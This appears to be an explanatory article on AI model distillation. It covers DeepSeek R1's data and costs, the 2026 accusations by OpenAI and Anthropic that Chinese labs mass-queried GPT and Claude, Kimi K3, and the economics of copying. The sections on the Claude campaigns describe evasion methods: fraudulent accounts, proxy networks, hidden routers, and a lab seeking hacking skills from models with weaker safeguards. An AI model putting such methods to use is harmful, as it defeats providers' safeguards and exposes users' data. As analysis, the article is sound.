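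Output from another company's model could also have entered the training data at other points, after reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek's staff rewrote some of it in a conversational style, gave the results as examples to a language model that rewrote more, and then checked that model's work. DeepSeek does not name the model in its general account of this step, though it says it used V3 for much of the detailed rewriting.

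DeepSeek also reused some of V3's training examples among the roughly 200,000 that taught R1 about writing, translation, factual questions and how to describe itself. DeepSeek says that V2.5, an earlier model, wrote answers of this kind for V3 and that people checked them, but this leaves open what V2.5 was trained on. Its account of the mathematics is more reassuring. It says that all the problems it used after training the base model came from competitions held before 2023, and ChatGPT had come out only a month earlier, at the end of November 2022.

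DeepSeek told peer reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. This denial does not cover answers without reasoning, or the models of other companies such as Anthropic.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, nevertheless found the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 had not been trained on OpenAI examples. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without such examples.

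Peer reviewers can question a company's account of its training data, but they don't normally inspect its servers to check it. DeepSeek released only samples of its training data, and in December 2025 Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found no information about how the company acquires data.

Some critics have overstated what DeepSeek's paper describes. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve R1. The paper does describe material from outside the company, such as web pages and competition problems, but it does not describe deliberately training R1 on a rival's answers.

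### What the $5.6 million covers

The low cost attributed to R1 made the accusations seem more plausible, since copying would explain how DeepSeek had spent so little. But the well-known figure was for V3, and CTV News reported that DeepSeek published no estimate for R1 until the Nature paper. The table combines the V3 costs from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) with the R1 costs published later.

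| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

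DeepSeek calculated these figures by multiplying the hours its chips spent on the training runs by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It did not actually pay this rent, because it trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $61 million.

DeepSeek warned that its cost figure for V3 left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of obtaining data. It should therefore be compared with the cost of rival models' final training runs, which Scientific American puts at tens of millions of dollars, not with the billions that American companies spend on data centres.

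The number of hours is believable. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight in use and each word fragment. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, so its main training run needed about

$$6 \times (37\times10^{9}) \times (14.8\times10^{12}) \approx 3.3\times10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

Spread over 2,664,000 chip hours, the computation comes to about 340 trillion operations a second per chip. That is roughly a third of an H800's top speed in a common number format, which is a normal level of efficiency. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million hours from slightly different assumptions. Outsiders can confirm the 37 billion parameter figure from the published weights, but they have to trust DeepSeek about the amount of text.

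V3's design also explains much of the saving. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 30.84 million chip hours to train, about 11 times as many as V3. The Llama model uses all of its 405 billion weights for every word, also about 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. Distillation might help explain why V3 was so good, but it isn't needed to explain why the main training run was so short.

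In their joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek had allegedly obtained by distillation. This criticism depends on the allegation being true. Even then, the data might have been cheap. The 800,000 or so examples used to train R1 contain about 4.3 billion word fragments. At OpenAI's list prices around the time of R1's release, that much output would have cost about $43,000 from GPT-4o or $259,000 from o1. A company copying a model this way might have collected many times more data than it used, but it would have saved far more by not having to spend what OpenAI had spent on building that model.

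The advisory is also hard to apply to the original R1. It lists models that DeepSeek allegedly copied to train R1 and V3, but several of them, including GPT-5, came out after January 2025 and could have helped only with later versions. The agencies' complaint that the public figure understates the cost is fair, but the costs of research, staff and hardware are enough to justify it, even without distillation.

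### Clues in a model's own answers

Some people looked for signs of copying in the models' answers, which anyone could examine. Soon after V3 came out in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes said it was ChatGPT. In one researcher's test, it did so in five of eight attempts. A language model has no built-in record of where it came from, and V3 could have picked up the claim from the web, where by 2024 many pages showed a chatbot introducing itself as ChatGPT. Many people still took the answers as a confession.

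The same thing has happened to companies that nobody suspected of copying. In December 2023, users found that Google's Gemini sometimes identified itself in Chinese as Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu. A model that gives its correct name proves little either, because a developer that copied ChatGPT can delete every mention of it from the training data and add examples that give the right name. R1's training included examples of how to describe itself, but most developers use such examples for ordinary reasons.

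Similar phrasing is somewhat better evidence because it is harder to remove. In March 2025, Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that its classifier had attributed about 74 per cent of a sample of R1's writing to OpenAI's models. R1 may therefore have learned from text that OpenAI's models wrote, but the result does not show whether DeepSeek collected that text through the API or found it on the web. The Berkeley experiments of 2023 also showed that a model trained on ChatGPT's output can pick up its style without gaining its ability, so a resemblance in ordinary prose reveals very little about how R1 learned mathematics.

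### OpenAI's memo to Congress

Account records are stronger evidence because they can connect particular people with particular requests. OpenAI relied on them in a memo dated 12 February 2026 to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work and said it had detected new methods of getting past its defences. OpenAI had begun raising the issue privately soon after R1's release, according to Bloomberg's report on the memo, carried by the Taipei Times (2026).

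The memo was much more direct than OpenAI's statement of January 2025. OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways to get around its restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from, according to a Reuters report in The News. It also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access US AI models and obtain outputs for distillation". DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, treated the memo as an allegation of theft.

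If OpenAI's account is accurate, DeepSeek's staff took deliberate steps to collect training data and hide who they were, which would be hard to explain as accidental contamination from the web. But outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for who controlled the accounts and what their requests contained. OpenAI had a commercial interest in restricting a cheaper competitor, and it was writing to a committee that already regarded DeepSeek as a threat.

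The contents of the requests matter because DeepSeek had uses for OpenAI's models other than training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports comparing R1 with GPT-4o and using OpenAI's models to judge answers in tests. Testing can take many requests. Asking a model each of the 30 AIME problems 64 times, as DeepSeek did to get reliable scores, takes 1,920 requests for one small exam. Testing would not normally require hidden routers, although a Chinese company might use them because OpenAI had stopped serving API customers in China in July 2024. Logs full of varied questions, with requests for detailed working, would be much clearer evidence of training.

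Even complete logs from OpenAI would not show how much DeepSeek gained. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions against DeepSeek, accepts that the gain from a particular campaign is hard to measure from outside. An investigator would need OpenAI's logs to identify the answers DeepSeek collected, and DeepSeek's training files to see which ones it used and for which model. No independent investigator is known to have had both. Later in February 2026, Anthropic published some figures, including a count of the exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek.

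## The copying campaigns against Claude, 2026

Anthropic published its first figures on the copying of Claude on 23 February 2026, eleven days after OpenAI's memo to Congress. It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese start-ups, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba, a far larger company. In September it named seven firms, including these four. Anthropic's counts are unusually detailed, but outsiders have had little chance to check them.

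### Three disclosures

In February, Anthropic gave a count for each firm but no dates. In a letter dated 10 June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic sent the letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, ahead of a hearing on AI. Reuters saw the letter and described it in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a report carried by AsiaOne.

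On 10 September, Anthropic also named Xiaomi, best known for its phones; Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China; and SenseTime, which first became known for facial recognition. Anthropic gave counts for five of the seven firms it named.

| Disclosed | Firm | Period counted | Exchanges, more than | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | 150,000 | – |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | 3.4 million | – |
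| February | MiniMax | Not given | 13 million | – |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June (45 days) | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July (92 days) | 151 million | 1.64 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July (92 days) | 23 million | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 864,000 |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
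| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| September | SenseTime, MiniMax | Not given | Not given | – |

The two Alibaba rows overlap by 36 days, from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If the traffic reported in the June letter was steady, about 23 million of its 28.8 million exchanges fell within those 36 days and are probably also in the September total. The campaign from 22 April to the end of July would then come to about 157 million exchanges, rather than the 180 million you get by adding the rows.

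Under the same assumption, about 128 million exchanges remain for the 56 days after 5 June, or 2.3 million a day, which is more than three times the earlier rate. Either the copying grew rapidly after Anthropic had detected it, which means Anthropic's defences were not stopping it, or Anthropic later traced much more of the May traffic to Alibaba than it had when it wrote to the senators, which means its June count was far too low.

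The totals are also a poor guide to which firm copied fastest. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers only two weeks, and DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. At that rate, DeepSeek would have passed its February figure in a little over four hours. Anthropic did not explain why it chose those two weeks, which may have been unusually busy.

Spreading requests over many accounts makes each account look ordinary. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, and those in the June letter about 1,150, or 26 a day. A programmer who works with Claude could easily send more. But at Alibaba's peak, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges in one day. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which would be strange for a person but not for a company running automated software. Anthropic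 described one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts and a second of unstated size, but did not explain how they relate to the 25,000 accounts in its letter.

### Proxy services and resold transcripts

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the firms generally went through proxy services, also called transfer stations. The operators of these services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards or API keys. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with those of unrelated customers. Such networks also spread their traffic across the cloud companies that resell Claude, so no single company sees all of it.

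Closing accounts therefore has a limited effect. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some accounts in the second pool were also relaying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, evidently because the firms were customers of the same proxy networks.

Some proxy operators also sell transcripts of their users' exchanges, often without the users' knowledge. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. A laboratory that buys transcripts can train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests, which may be why Anthropic gave no count for SenseTime. The transcripts also contain problems from people's own work, which gives them an advantage over questions that a laboratory invents.

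Anthropic says that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, even MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax wanted to collect users' exchanges with the models. That is plausible, but MiniMax may also have wanted to make money by reselling American models in China, and Anthropic did not report seeing it train on what the service collected.

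Three firms used their own customers as a source of questions. Moonshot forwarded some requests for its Kimi models to Claude and presented Claude's answers to customers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. People who compared Kimi with Claude during those days may sometimes have received Claude's answers from both.

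At 30,000 a day, the forwarded requests would make up about an eighth of Moonshot's average traffic to Claude between May and July, so most of that traffic probably had other sources. DeepSeek was more selective, picking out users who reached its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode and forwarding some of their requests to Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models.

Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models but kept the sessions and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. It also offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro and then extended it. Anthropic says Xiaomi "may have" done this to attract international developers whose work it could use in the same way. Most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending, which is consistent with that explanation, but companies also offer free trials for ordinary commercial reasons.

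### What the firms wanted from Claude

Most of the campaigns sought the skills that make Claude commercially valuable. MiniMax concentrated on programming and tool use. Moonshot sought both, along with data analysis, image understanding and examples for building a model that can operate a computer. Alibaba's requests covered software engineering, long tasks and kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs a model. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Alibaba was the first large Chinese technology conglomerate Anthropic had accused.

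Anthropic says that several of the campaigns obtained Claude's reasoning traces. In others, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, Xiaomi had it judge the quality of answers, and Zhipu used it to score and filter training data. DeepSeek also asked Claude for acceptable ways to respond to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarian rule. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from subjects that China censors.

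Some of the firms also used Claude for engineering work. Alibaba used it to develop training environments and study new model designs. SenseTime used it to write the software for its distillation project, then to start and monitor training runs. This benefit is separate from copying, because it speeds up a laboratory's research even if none of Claude's answers enter a training set. An American start-up could pay for the same help, subject to Anthropic's terms.

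When a developer improves its model, copyists can collect better outputs. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's first campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. MiniMax was presumably watching for new releases and had a system that could switch models almost at once.

Stronger safeguards also had an effect, though partly by shifting the copying to other models. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect examples of hacking skill from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable's safeguards interfered, and Zhipu eventually gave up on it. Its employees then turned to another American developer's leading model, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's responses. Anthropic says they chose both models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

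Anthropic can fairly present this as a success for Fable, but Zhipu still found a model to copy from. When several developers' models share a skill, that skill is only as well protected as the least protected model, and developers often keep selling older models alongside new ones. Anthropic reported no attempts to copy its restricted Mythos models.

### Customers who did not know

Kimi and DeepSeek users may have unknowingly sent their requests to Anthropic, an American company. Among the requests that Moonshot forwarded, Anthropic found one from a user it believes had links to the Chinese military. The user had loaded footage and data from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some outside military sites, and asked whether one tracked person was behaving abnormally. An engineer building a system for a large state-owned company revealed internal code and working login details from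 several Chinese firms.

DeepSeek forwarded the plans of a Chinese technology company's main AI programme. It also passed on requests from an IT worker handling data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry, and these requests contained working credentials for a government database. Police contractors in a Chinese city used what they thought was DeepSeek to build a tool that compares people's movements with police records.

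Xiaomi's traffic involved more ordinary users. It contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people writing in at least a dozen languages. Many of them had reached Xiaomi's models through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic had no indication that data about Americans was exposed. It said the three firms' practices were probably inconsistent with privacy law and with their own terms of service. Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had notified its customers.

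These users have a complaint whether or not distillation is theft. They trusted one company with their data, and it gave the data to another. The proxy networks in between could have kept copies too. Anthropic's investigators evidently read enough of the requests to describe them in public, so if Anthropic is right about where the data came from, outsiders did see it.

Anthropic's claim that Chinese models had leaked Chinese users' data had consequences in China. The business magazine Caixin put it in the headline of *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). By 22 September, China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to people who spoke to The Information for *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) reported that Alibaba's much larger campaign was not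 the focus. The regulator seems to care more about data leaving China than about copying. It can also settle the matter more easily than any foreign critic, because it can demand the firms' records of where they sent their customers' requests.

### How Anthropic attributes a campaign

Anthropic first has to recognise that separate accounts belong together, and then work out who controls them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic connects a group of accounts to a firm by comparing the IP addresses and metadata of their requests, and the servers involved. It says other companies sometimes saw the same people doing the same things on their systems.

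Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and found that information attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. These links to individuals are the strongest evidence it described. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. Anthropic said in February and again in September that it had high confidence in its attributions.

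If SenseTime's engineers asked Claude to write their distillation software, Anthropic could read in the requests what the software was for. This would help explain how it knows about bought transcripts and other activity outside its own systems, although Anthropic did not say so.

Shared proxy networks make attribution errors more likely. The same account may carry Alibaba's requests in the morning and DeepSeek's or a student's in the afternoon. Anthropic's count for a firm will be too high if it includes every exchange on such an account, and too low if it includes only those it can clearly identify. Anthropic gave no margin of error and did not describe how it divided mixed traffic. Identifying an employee also does not establish who approved the work, although millions of exchanges a day would be hard to run without the company's knowledge.

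Outsiders can check little of Anthropic's account. They can compare it with MiniMax's release dates, or look for the shell company if they can guess its name, but they cannot see the requests, account records or payment details. In the same September report, Anthropic published web and network addresses for a fraudulent dating-app business so that others could look for them, but it listed nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. It may have feared helping the copyists, and it says it shares technical indicators privately with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. The advisory that US agencies issued shortly before the report supports the general accusation, but the public cannot tell how much the agencies relied on information from Anthropic and other developers.

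Google offers some independent support for the claim that such copying happens. In February 2026, its Threat Intelligence Group reported frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to extract Gemini's abilities. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts and appeared to seek Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign as it happened and reduced the risk. The campaign was close in scale to the one Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek that month, but Google named no firm, so its report cannot confirm any of Anthropic's attributions. Google is also not a neutral party, because it competes with the Chinese developers and is an investor in Anthropic.

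### What the accused answered

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment in February, according to Newswav's *Chinese AI firms accused of illicitly copying Claude model*. Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters in June. By 20 July the companies had still not responded to the accusations, according to Сизов (2026), in *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since lawyers might advise a company to say nothing whether or not the accusation is true.

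The Chinese government responded on their behalf. The introduction to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, points out that in July the commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The two claims are compatible if the ministry meant that Chinese companies distil only their own models. Otherwise, the second sounds more like a defence of the practice than a denial. After the September disclosure, the foreign ministry accused Anthropic's side of distorting facts and smearing China, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. In the reported remarks, neither ministry addressed the account numbers or the forwarded requests.

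Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, told the state-owned Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). He said Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying transcripts.

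Chen and Zhang also quoted Elon Musk, who said in February that Anthropic was itself guilty of stealing training data on a massive scale. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books. That came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works (Fortune, 2026). The comparison weakens Anthropic's moral position but has no bearing on whether DeepSeek's staff opened false accounts.

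*中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title calls the founders of China's AI companies politically foolish, takes the accusations more seriously. Published on the business site Huxiu, it objects that Anthropic uses "distillation attack" for three separate wrongs, which are breaking a contract, opening fake accounts and secretly forwarding customers' data. In its view, Anthropic combined them to persuade Congress to outlaw training on another model's output. The distinction is useful because the evidence of fraud could be sound even if training on the answers is lawful, and a firm that bought transcripts might have opened no fake accounts. The commentary also credits ByteDance with having banned distillation, after its experience with TikTok taught it how quickly a commercial dispute can become a matter of national security.

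### What a count of exchanges leaves out

Anthropic is both the main source of evidence for the copying and the target of the alleged campaigns. It competes with the firms it accuses, and it supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. In February it argued that the firms' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and so should not be treated as proof that the limits have failed. The disclosures therefore support a policy it already favoured. However, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) asked in June whether the alleged copying had damaged its competitive edge, so the company also had some reason not to exaggerate how much of its product rivals had obtained.

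Even an accurate count of exchanges would not measure how much a rival learned from them. One exchange may be a short answer or a single step in a long programming job. If a typical job took 100 steps, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would represent about 1.5 million jobs. Some exchanges never become training examples. Most of the 3 million that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June went toward cleaning up material Zhipu had already collected, and Moonshot may not have saved everything it forwarded.

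Alibaba may also have discarded most of its 151 million answers. That is almost 190 times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune its small models, so Alibaba could be selective. If each answer contained 1,000 word fragments, the output would cost about $3.8 million at Opus's list price of $25 per million fragments. The text sent to the model would cost extra, possibly much more for long programming sessions, but a company of Alibaba's size could pay it. Anthropic did not say how much of the traffic was paid for.

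It did say that Alibaba used the exchanges to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but didn't explain how it knew. Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 models in February 2026, so the exchanges counted from May to July could have contributed only to later versions. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, led to a similar argument over how much it owed to Claude, and that outside researchers complained about the lack of public evidence.

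MiniMax's first campaign might have provided a better measure. Anthropic detected it before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could follow events from data collection to launch. But Anthropic published no comparison of that model with its predecessor, and a comparison would also have reflected any improvements MiniMax's own researchers had made in the meantime.

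## Kimi K3 and what competitors gain by copying

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said came close to Claude Fable 5. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers in blind tests by the evaluation company Arena preferred K3 to every leading American model for programming the front end, the part of a website or application that users see. Moonshot charges $15 per million word fragments of output, compared with $50 for Fable, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, compared investors' reaction with the sell-off that followed DeepSeek's R1.

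Six days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, accused Moonshot of theft. He wrote on X that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to Acharya and Chiacu (2026) in *China’s Moonshot tapped Anthropic’s Fable for latest AI model, official says*. Shen reports that outside researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

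China's commerce ministry issued a denial in July, which CSET describes as the Chinese government's first direct response to the claims about K3. The ministry objected that American officials had ignored the "extremely short interval" between the releases of American and Chinese models. It presumably meant that Moonshot had not had time to copy Fable.

### Whether Fable could have taught K3

The dates partly support the ministry's argument. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot unveiled K3. According to Acharya and Chiacu, the US government had Fable withdrawn over security concerns about a month before K3's launch, so Moonshot may have had only a week or so to collect Fable's answers.

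A week is long enough to collect a useful amount of data. Anthropic's September figures for Moonshot average 250,000 exchanges a day, or 1.75 million a week. Using the data in the remaining month would have been much harder.

Nathan Lambert, who has written a textbook on the later stages of training, concludes in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher. He thinks a teacher's answers are most useful early in those stages, when the student learns from perhaps a million prompts with good responses. The developer then spends a long time generating and filtering more data, and then improving the model through extensive reinforcement learning. Moonshot would have had to finish most of this work before Fable went on sale.

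Kratsios could still be right in a narrower sense. Moonshot might have used Fable for a late round of fine-tuning, for grading answers, or for helping its engineers. The government may also have information about access that began before the public release. But a late contribution would probably have been small. Lambert doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models as graders during reinforcement learning, because the results are messy and the models are too expensive.

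Earlier Claude models are more plausible sources of training data for K3 than Fable is. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February took place well before K3's launch, and the one it reported in September had begun by May. K3 may therefore have benefited a good deal from those earlier models and little or not at all from Fable.

### How close the followers are

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington research group that promotes American leadership in technology, compares the best US and Chinese models in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, Fable 5 scores 163 and K3 scores 158.

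Five points on such an index mean little by themselves, but the leaders' past progress shows roughly how much time they represent. SCSP puts the best American score in January 2025 at about 142. The top score then rose to Fable's 163 in about 17 months, or about 1.2 points a month. At that pace, K3 was about four months behind.

More recent estimates are similar. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in hacking ability. For comparison, Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months.

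These comparisons leave out models that developers keep to themselves or offer only to selected customers, so the true lead is probably longer. However, competitors cannot easily learn from models they have no access to.

### The follower's choice

A company a few months behind can do all the work itself or copy part of it. Copying makes commercial sense when the value of arriving sooner is greater than the cost of the queries plus the expected penalty:

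$$v\,m > C + pF$$

Here *v* is the value of having the new model one month earlier, *m* is the number of months that copying saves, *C* is the cost of collecting the answers, *p* is the chance of a penalty, and *F* is the cost of that penalty.

Fortune reports that Moonshot's recurring revenue exceeded $200 million a year, or about $17 million a month, so suppose for illustration that each month saved is worth $15 million and that copying saves two months. If each answer contained 1,000 word fragments, the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot would cost about $1.15 million at Fable's output price. Suppose the total is $5 million, including the text sent to the model, false accounts and engineers' time. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance of a penalty that costs the company $100 million, such as the loss of foreign customers after sanctions.

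The company then gains $30 million at an expected cost of $15 million, so it copies. The table changes one circumstance at a time, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Circumstances | Value per month | Months saved | Gain | Queries | Expected penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15 | 2 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Half as many chips | 15 | 4 | 60 | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| Models last 12 months, not six | 7.5 | 2 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
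| Smaller lead to close | 30 | 1 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Penalty three times as likely | 15 | 2 | 30 | 5 | 30 | −5 |

Copying is more attractive to a company with few chips because the same work takes it longer. If copying saves 20 million hours of chip time, a company with 10 million hours a month saves two months, and one with half as many chips saves four. The effect is limited because the company still needs chips to train on the copied model's answers and to serve customers.

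Short release cycles also favour copying. Suppose a model earns $90 million before a better one replaces it. Each month on the market is worth $15 million if the replacement arrives after six months, but only $7.5 million if it arrives after a year, and in this example copying then no longer pays. However, frequent releases also make more work for copyists, who have to collect new answers whenever the teacher improves.

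A smaller lead can make copying either more or less valuable to a competitor. Customers rarely switch to a model that is obviously worse, so narrowing the gap from 26 points to 24 might win none of them, while narrowing it from five to three might win many. But a student model that is close to its teacher has less to learn. In the table, each month is worth twice as much but the number of months halves, so the company's total gain stays the same.

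The starting case probably understates the incentive to copy. Fortune also reports that Moonshot raised $2 billion in May at a valuation above $20 billion. If a successful launch raised that valuation by 1 per cent, the owners would gain $200 million, far more than the revenue in the starting case. The chance of a penalty may also be lower than the starting case assumes. Just Security described the balance for Chinese copyists as "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost". With no penalty, the company in the starting case would gain from copying if it saved more than ten days.

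The calculation leaves out the law and conscience, which stop some companies from copying even when it would benefit them. It also assumes the company knows how much time copying will save, but managers have to guess. A laboratory that sees its competitors copying may start copying too, for fear of being the only one that doesn't.

### The leader's choice

A frontier developer could prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions this as one of the limits on what a follower can gain by copying. But Just Security points out that American developers spend billions on training and recover the money by selling access. If one developer withholds its model, customers can go to another that sells a model nearly as good.

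Most developers therefore sell access with restrictions, but these drive away customers too. Identity checks put off some honest buyers. Hidden reasoning makes a model harder to trust, because a customer who gets a wrong answer cannot see where the reasoning went wrong. An open-weight competitor avoids this problem because whoever runs the model can see everything it writes. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* adds that K3 accepts many requests that Fable refuses.

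A restriction is worthwhile for the developer when

$$sH > L$$

where *H* is the monthly harm that copying does to its business, *s* is the share of that harm the restriction prevents, and *L* is the profit it loses from customers who leave. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a month from access and a new restriction drives away 3 per cent of it, or $15 million. If the restriction prevents half the harm, it pays for itself once copying costs the developer more than $30 million a month.

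The value of *s* depends on other developers. In November, Reuters reported that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs harder to copy. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the report and adds that OpenAI had separately accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. A developer that completely blocks a company from copying its models still faces the new competitor if that company distills another developer's models instead. If the restriction in the example prevented only a tenth of the harm for this reason, copying would have to cost the developer more than $150 million a month to justify the restriction.

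Each developer would therefore like the others to impose restrictions while it keeps selling freely. But Google and Meta may not have had lax defences. Reuters' source said their latest releases had also made them attractive substitutes.

### Security in a race

The same pressure affects spending on the security of weights and research knowledge. Strict security slows research, as RAND's experts complained, and a month's delay matters more when a competitor is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a related problem, in which teams racing to build a powerful AI can gain speed by skimping on safety precautions, which could include security. More teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger.

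A developer with a short lead has less to lose from a theft. Suppose some security measures reduce the chance of losing the weights by 20 percentage points but delay research by a month. If a theft would wipe out a 12-month lead, the measures save 2.4 months of lead on average, which is worth the delay. If the lead is only three months, they save 0.6 months, which is less than the delay. A company that thinks only of its position in the race may therefore spend less on security as its competitors catch up, even if those competitors are becoming more eager to steal.

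The company's calculation also omits harm to other people. A thief could remove a model's safeguards and use the model for hacking, and most of the victims would have no connection to the developer. This is a common argument for governments to require or pay for some of the security.

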